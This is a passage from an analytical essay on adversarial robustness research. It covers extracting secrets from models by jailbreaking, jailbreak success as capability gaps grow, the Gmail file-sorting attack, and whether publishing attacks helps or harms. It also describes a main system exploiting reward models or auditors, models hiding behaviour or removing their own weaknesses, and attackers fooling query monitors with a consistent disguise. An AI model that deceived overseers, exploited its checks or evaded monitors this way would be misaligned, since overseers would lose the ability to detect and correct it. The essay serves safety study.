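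The results support the claim that overseers can extract secrets from a vulnerable model, and the auditors were much smaller than the models they questioned. But the auditors didn't have to find out whether there was a secret or what kind it was. When the secret was the user's gender, there were only two possible answers, so a random guess was right half the time. An overseer who doesn't know whether a model has a secret faces a harder task, and she can conclude little from a failed attack, as in tests of robustness.

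The secrets were also artificial. The researchers had trained the models to resist direct attempts to extract the secret. A developer, or an AI system that controls its own training, could also train a model to resist the more successful techniques, and the experiment doesn't show how well those techniques would work after such training.

Overseers who can no longer jailbreak a model might still be able to investigate it through its internal signals, if they have its weights. A model that acts on a secret must represent it somewhere, and making the model robust to deceptive inputs needn't remove that representation. Outside auditors would lose more if jailbreaks stopped working, because developers seldom let them see a model's internal signals before its release.

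### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Overseers may eventually have to question systems that are more capable than they are. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models write jailbreaks for other language models. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 different targets. The attackers were open-weight models whose safety training the researchers had undone so that they wouldn't refuse. The four attack methods imitated human testers. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

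The researchers measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets usually resisted better. If the attacker's exam score is $a$ and the target's is $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

It is zero when the two scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For a typical target, the success rate $s$ follows the curve

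$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how human testers will fare, on the assumption that a tester would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula gives these success rates for such a tester:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 91% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the tester's) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

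If the forecast is right, human testers will lose most of their ability to jailbreak models just as those models become more capable than people. Trying to jailbreak a highly capable system into confessing would then be less likely to work.

Some evidence suggests that the relationship holds beyond the models used to fit it. A curve fitted to one family of open-weight models closely matched the results for leading models from Google and OpenAI. But the best attacker in the study scored only about 62% on the exam, and no people took part, so the forecast for human testers extrapolates far beyond the data. The forecast is also very sensitive to small differences between high exam scores. In the formula, an improvement from 95% to 98% counts as much as one from 80% to 91%, although a few faulty exam questions could account for much of the first improvement.

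The study also can't separate the effect of a target's capability from the effect of its safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect intensive safety training was the reason. If more capable models have generally had better safety training, part of the apparent effect of capability comes from that training.

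People may also do better than a fixed exam score suggests, because they learn from each other's successes. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues analysed, people as a group beat automated search. The researchers acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a human tester might try.

In the board game Go, a much weaker attacker can still win if it has enough practice against its target. Gleave describes an experiment he ran with Wang and colleagues on the Go program KataGo. They trained an attacking program with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Giving KataGo much more time to search for good moves helped but didn't solve the problem. A later attacker won 76% of its games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, thousands of times more than it needs to beat people.

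A Go player on the team then adapted the attacker's strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, frequently beat another strong program with it. People may therefore be able to exploit weaknesses they could never have found alone.

Overseers are in a better position than the attackers in the jailbreak study, because they can make far more than 25 attempts and may have the target's weights. Searching for the right text is harder than searching for moves in a game with clear rules and a definite winner, so the Go result doesn't guarantee that overseers will succeed. But it does suggest that overseers of highly capable systems will need automated attackers, which they must also be able to rely on.

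### The main system and its helpers

In his reply to the commenter, Gleave agreed that weaknesses in some systems could be desirable. In his post, he distinguishes between the main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which people use to train or check it. He worries mostly about weaknesses in the helpers. For example, a reward model learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers, and the language model is then trained to earn higher scores. If the reward model scores some kind of nonsense highly, the training will steer the language model towards producing it.

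The post rates how likely the main system is to exploit its helpers under different approaches. These are subjective judgements, not measurements.

| How people train or check the main system | Its ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers score its work during training | Medium | High | High |
| It learns to imitate human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
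| Copies of an imitation-trained model answer parts of a question for one another | High | Low | Medium |
| Helpers only audit it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

On this view, overseers should ideally be able to attack the main system while using helpers that it can't attack. The auditors in the secret-keeping experiment served as helpers. They read text from the model they were investigating, so a model that could plant instructions in its answers might be able to mislead them.

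Hardening the helpers while leaving the main system open to attack is difficult because knowledge about robustness applies to both. If the main system and its helpers are all language models, a method that hardens the helpers will probably harden the main system as well. The overseers can choose not to apply it to the main system, but that choice has little effect once the main system can carry out its own training, because it could then apply the method to itself.

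Gleave recommends designing the arrangement to tolerate some weak helpers. An auditing tool, for example, should run where the main system can't query it, and its results shouldn't feed back into training. Overseers can also use several helpers that work in different ways, because one that isn't fooled may be enough to alert them to a problem. One helper could attack the main system, and another could read its internal signals.

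Another comment in the same discussion disputes how robust the helpers need to be. Suppose the main system finds a kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly. If people keep rating new answers during training, they will soon see some of these and mark them down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. A weak reward model would then mainly require people to rate more answers. If this is right, leaving robustness unsolved is less risky than the post suggests.

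Gleave accepted part of this but doubted that people could supply corrections fast enough for systems that learn to do things no person can. His main concern was that even a temporary error might reward harmful behaviour, and that later training might teach the system to hide it instead of removing it. The commenter thought that such errors would mostly just make the system less useful, and that companies would have commercial reasons to fix them early.

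One of Gleave's suggestions would reduce the danger. After people correct the reward model, the developer could return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the corrected scores. The final system would then never have received the mistaken rewards. However, Gleave expected this method to need many more human ratings.

### Weaknesses for overseers only

Criminals, hostile governments and other AI systems could exploit the same weaknesses that overseers would use. Gleave thought this risk might be acceptable for a system that is cut off from outside networks and used only to help build a more robust successor. Leaving the weaknesses in a product with millions of users would mean accepting the misuse that developers now spend so much to prevent.

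The secret-keeping experiment suggests a better way to give overseers an advantage over outsiders than deliberately leaving weaknesses in the public product. One of the most successful techniques requires the model to write the user's part of a conversation, which ordinary customers usually can't make it do. A developer could harden a model against everything customers can send and still use this kind of access in an audit, provided the hardening doesn't also protect the secrets from her.

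The commenter instead suggested making models robust in general but keeping a few weaknesses that only the overseers know about. Gleave added that cryptography might make such weaknesses very hard to discover. Undetectable backdoors of this kind exist in theory, but they let the key holder choose the model's answer, which is little use in an investigation. An overseer who wants to know whether a model broke into a server doesn't know the right answer, so she learns nothing by forcing the model to say "yes".

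To learn a model's secrets, an overseer would need a trigger that makes the model report honestly, whatever the truth is. Developers could train the model to respond to this trigger on questions whose answers they know, but they couldn't easily tell whether it also works on secrets they don't know about. A trigger that makes the model stop working would be easier to test, because the overseer can see whether it has stopped. Anyone who stole either trigger could use it too, and a system that trained its own successor might not pass the weakness on.

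### How long would the tool work?

Gleave expected highly advanced systems to eventually make themselves robust if robustness is practically solvable. That might leave only a short period when AI systems are dangerous and deceptive enough to need such tests but not yet able to resist them. The commenter saw a similar problem, because attacks would matter most once AI systems had begun training themselves without permission, when they could also start removing their weaknesses.

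The post's own forecasts imply that the tool could remain usable for longer than this. They give a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. That makes an 80% chance that AI systems are still vulnerable when they become transformative, and in nearly half of those cases they stay vulnerable. These are one author's estimates from 2023, and the short period he described applies only if a solution exists.

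The post also counts robustness as "solved" once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Overseers might still be able to extract secrets from a system that meets this standard. Another commenter objected that the definition doesn't distinguish systems that nobody can exploit from systems that nobody will exploit. For example, an AI system that has taken over the world might have plenty of weaknesses but no one left to exploit them.

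A later FAR.AI talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, called it far from obvious whether the first models capable of serious large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. If they are, attacks on them could serve as an early warning, which Gleave thought was the use most likely to remain possible if the period of vulnerability is short. One verified confession of a break-in could alert people while they can still retrain the system or shut it down. To get that warning in time, overseers would have to attack systems routinely, including ones they have no reason to suspect.

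## Is research on robustness and attacks worth doing?

Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples since 2014. Some critics, including a few who helped start the field, think much of this effort went into the wrong problem.

### Do attackers need tiny changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody can see, but found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with cropped edges. A spammer writes her message from scratch, so it doesn't have to look like an existing one. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

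They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Hardening the model helps this attacker whenever it lowers accuracy on such images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training at 8 levels raised the attack's success rate per image from 7.8% to 20.4%.

Robustness to small changes also carried over poorly to larger ones. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel better than any other at the time. When Gilmer and colleagues scribbled over the background but left the digits readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Lines drawn across the image at random angles fooled it after a median of six tries.

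Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on one point. They argue that a model which makes more mistakes should be easier to attack. He thought it matters more whether an attacker can find the mistakes easily and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacks, a model with clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ is right on

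$$(1-q)\,c + q\,r$$

of all inputs. Hardening that costs $\Delta c$ in clean accuracy and gains $\Delta r$ in robust accuracy therefore pays off when $q$ is above $\Delta c/(\Delta c+\Delta r)$. For the network of Tsipras and colleagues, which lost 12.6 points and gained 41.9, that threshold is 23%. For MeanSparse, which loses about 2 points compared with similar undefended networks and gains 75.3, it is under 3%. Hardening is now worthwhile at much lower rates of attack, but only if the attackers keep to the 8-level budget.

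Researchers, including Carlini and colleagues, usually defend small perturbation budgets as a minimum standard for any model that has to face a less restricted attacker. This reasoning is sound when the realistic attacker could also make the small changes, as could someone free to alter a photograph in any way that leaves it recognisable.

The case for this research is weaker when attackers can't set the inputs freely or compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes this situation in network intrusion detection systems. The measurements these systems use constrain one another, and outsiders can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries. Failing a white-box test, which gives the attacker full access to the model, is therefore poor evidence that a real intruder would succeed.

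Carlini and colleagues also give two reasons for the research that apply even without a real attacker. Searching for the worst case can expose rare failures that might otherwise happen by chance, and it shows how far a model's judgement still is from a person's.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that the small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They see little hope for vaguer problems, such as preventing harmful answers, if researchers can't solve one with exact rules. But Goodfellow and colleagues had chosen small changes as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems, and by 2018 the best solutions mostly hadn't. The small-change test is a good way to reject defences, but it is less reliable for guiding their design.

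### What attackers have actually done

So far, the evidence on whether attackers use these methods mostly supports the critics. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, concluded that attackers generally use simple tactics. In a talk on the study, Apruzzese (2023) reported that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had found no case that stemmed from adversarial examples. The team then examined a security company's phishing detector, which had returned uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. A phisher can cause this kind of uncertainty by putting a company's logo in capitals or a different font.

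*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known cases of supposedly real attacks. In some, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved a realistic attacker's goal, or ordinary measures outside machine learning would have largely prevented it. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence that anyone uses gradients to evade intrusion detection in the real world.

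A successful evasion may leave no trace, so an empty incident list doesn't prove that no evasions occurred. In at least one important system, an adversarial example was also an easier way in than the alternatives. Gmail checks attachments in three stages: a quick scan for known malware, a step that identifies the file type, and a specialised scanner for that type. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a model that Gmail uses in the second stage. Their attack could send a malicious PDF to the scanner for Windows programs, which is not designed to recognise it.

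Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika, the model Gmail uses to sort files, 90% of the time. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also got altered malware past the whole system. They agree that real attackers have very rarely used gradients to harm a working system, usually because an easier method was available, but in this case the file-sorting model was the easier target.

The Gmail case supports research on attacks more than it supports limiting those attacks to small perturbations. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes to measure how fragile the model is, not because malware authors are limited in how many bytes they can change.

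The complaint about realism is weaker for language models, because people do write jailbreaks and prompt injections. But *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) argues that many tests of these models are unrealistic too. Researchers often look for a single message that works and allow themselves unlimited attempts, whereas real conversations run over many turns and a company can ban a user who keeps trying. An attacker who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards with a little further training instead of writing a jailbreak.

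### Does robustness research speed up AI?

Some alignment researchers have a different worry, which is that adversarial training mainly makes AI systems more capable. It corrects a model's visible mistakes, and any developer wants that. If it speeds up AI development in general, it could bring forward the dangers it is meant to reduce. (They also object that it leaves only the invisible failures, and that it takes a lot of computing power.)

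Others reply that a product can become more valuable without becoming more capable. They define general capabilities as broad skills such as reasoning, planning and, for vision models, accuracy on ImageNet. Making an image network more robust to attacks usually lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so they think the work favours safety. They accept that if adversarial training became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, companies would rush to adopt it and safety researchers should work on something else.

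Robustness affects clean accuracy differently in different kinds of model. Robust ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy in Bunzel's figures, which fits the reply. In the text experiments by Howe and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered inputs usually held steady or improved. Even for images, robustness has benefits beyond resisting attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that hardened networks also coped better with corrupted images, which cameras often produce in ordinary use.

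Under this reply, the accuracy that models lose when made robust is evidence that the research is good for safety. But researchers are trying to eliminate that loss, and on CIFAR-10 they have eliminated much of it. If they succeeded, robust models would be more attractive to use, and the argument that the work doesn't advance capabilities would be weaker.

Robustness may speed up the release of AI systems more than their development. Anthropic's early biology classifier for Fable 5 may be an example. The classifier brought the release forward if the company would otherwise have waited, but made it safer if the company would have released the model anyway with weaker protection. Neither side has measured how much robustness research has added to general progress, so the objection remains plausible but unproven.

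### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

The Gmail study gives some support to both sides of this question. Google had released Magika openly, and Gmail was running the same weights, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a working security system. They needed only one key change to adapt a method that Zou and colleagues had published for attacking chatbots. A criminal with their skills could have done the same.

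But most of the researchers worked at Google, and they developed a defence with its engineers. Gmail was already using this defence when the paper came out. Against the defended model, even a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that open release may make attacks easier, but note that it also lets researchers study real systems and improve those systems' defences.

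A fix may stop only the reported attack. According to Rando and colleagues, developers of language models often respond to a new attack with a filter or extra training aimed at that attack. After Zou and colleagues published a method for generating attack prompts, companies blocked the prompts printed in the paper, but the method could still generate almost unlimited new ones.

There is little evidence on how often criminals use published attacks. The search of the AI Incident Database, which found nothing, suggests that years of papers on adversarial examples hadn't led to much visible harm by 2023. That is weak reassurance about language models, because jailbreaks need less expertise than gradient attacks and spread easily once someone posts them.

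The case for disclosure starts from the fact that keeping a weakness secret doesn't remove it. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Rando and colleagues warn that complicated, secret defences may protect users for a while but that outsiders can't test them properly, which has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

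Suppose criminals have a 3% chance each month of discovering a weakness on their own. If the researchers who found it tell nobody and it goes unfixed for three years, the criminals have a 67% chance of finding it. If the researchers report it privately and the company fixes it within three months, that chance is 9%, and publishing it afterwards does little harm to anyone who has installed the fix.

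Publishing an attack leads to repairs only when someone can still make them. A company can update a chatbot overnight, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and an artist can't protect a picture again after a copyist has saved it. When repair is impossible, publishing an attack still warns people not to rely on the defence, as tests of the image-protection tool Glaze did for artists, but it exposes people who have already relied on it. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for systems that one company runs and can change.

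### Are there cheaper ways to prevent misuse?

A company could also try to limit misuse without making its models much harder to fool. It could remove dangerous biology from the training data of its main model, then offer a second model that has this knowledge only to customers who prove who they are. Automated monitors would score every query to the second model, and people would read the most suspicious 0.1%. The company would ban anyone it caught misusing the model and report them to the police.

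Paying people to read every query would be expensive. At 15 seconds per query and a wage of \$5 an hour, reading one customer's 300 queries a month costs \$6.25, nearly a third of a \$20 subscription. Reading 0.1% of them costs less than a cent, but this relies on monitors to select the dangerous queries, and an attacker will try to fool the monitors as well as the model.

Supporters of this plan reply that the monitors can be fairly weak. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 answers and that the monitors catch only 5% of a skilled attacker's queries. The chance that she gets all 100 answers without being caught is

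$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The calculation assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. If the monitors always recognise one disguise in twenty and never recognise the others, they still catch 5% of queries on average, but an attacker who uses one disguise throughout has a 95% chance of getting all her answers. The plan therefore has to stop attackers from testing which disguises work. They should not find out that a monitor has flagged a query until the company bans them.

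The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 independent attackers each have a 0.6% chance of succeeding, there is about a 70% chance that at least one does. The company could respond to the first few confirmed cases by paying for more human review or closing the service, if it notices them in time.

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argue for a similar shift from the model to the whole system around it. They want companies to monitor entire conversations and users, ban the few people who make most of the harmful requests, and quickly fix weaknesses as they appear. They accept that any single answer that could cause a catastrophe has to be stopped in advance. They also want testers to attack the monitors, so research on attacks would continue with a different target.

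Developers' reports from 2026 mostly fit this view. OpenAI doesn't rely on refusal training alone for Astra. Anthropic's newest classifiers take little compute to run and seldom refuse requests, yet paid attackers in a bounty program needed 198,000 queries to find one serious attack. An ordinary customer who tried that often would probably be banned long before she succeeded, although she could spread the queries over many accounts. The bounty doesn't measure how much protection bans would add, because its participants could keep trying.

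These safeguards are good partly because of research on attacks, which Anthropic used to train and test its classifiers. The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against relying on the model alone, but not against robustness research. The figures also come from the companies themselves. Since companies have commercial reasons to prevent scandals, an outside researcher might still do more good on a problem companies neglect.

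Monitoring after the fact is least useful when harm happens quickly. The plan to catch people over the course of a hundred queries suits a model that gives advice, but a hacking agent can do damage within minutes, as agents often did in Tracebit's tests. Banning the user an hour later would be too late for the first victim, though it would protect the next one.

None of this protects a model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can't see the queries or ban a user, and further training can remove any resistance to jailbreaks. For such models, the most useful measure is probably to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though a model may still infer some of it from harmless textbooks.
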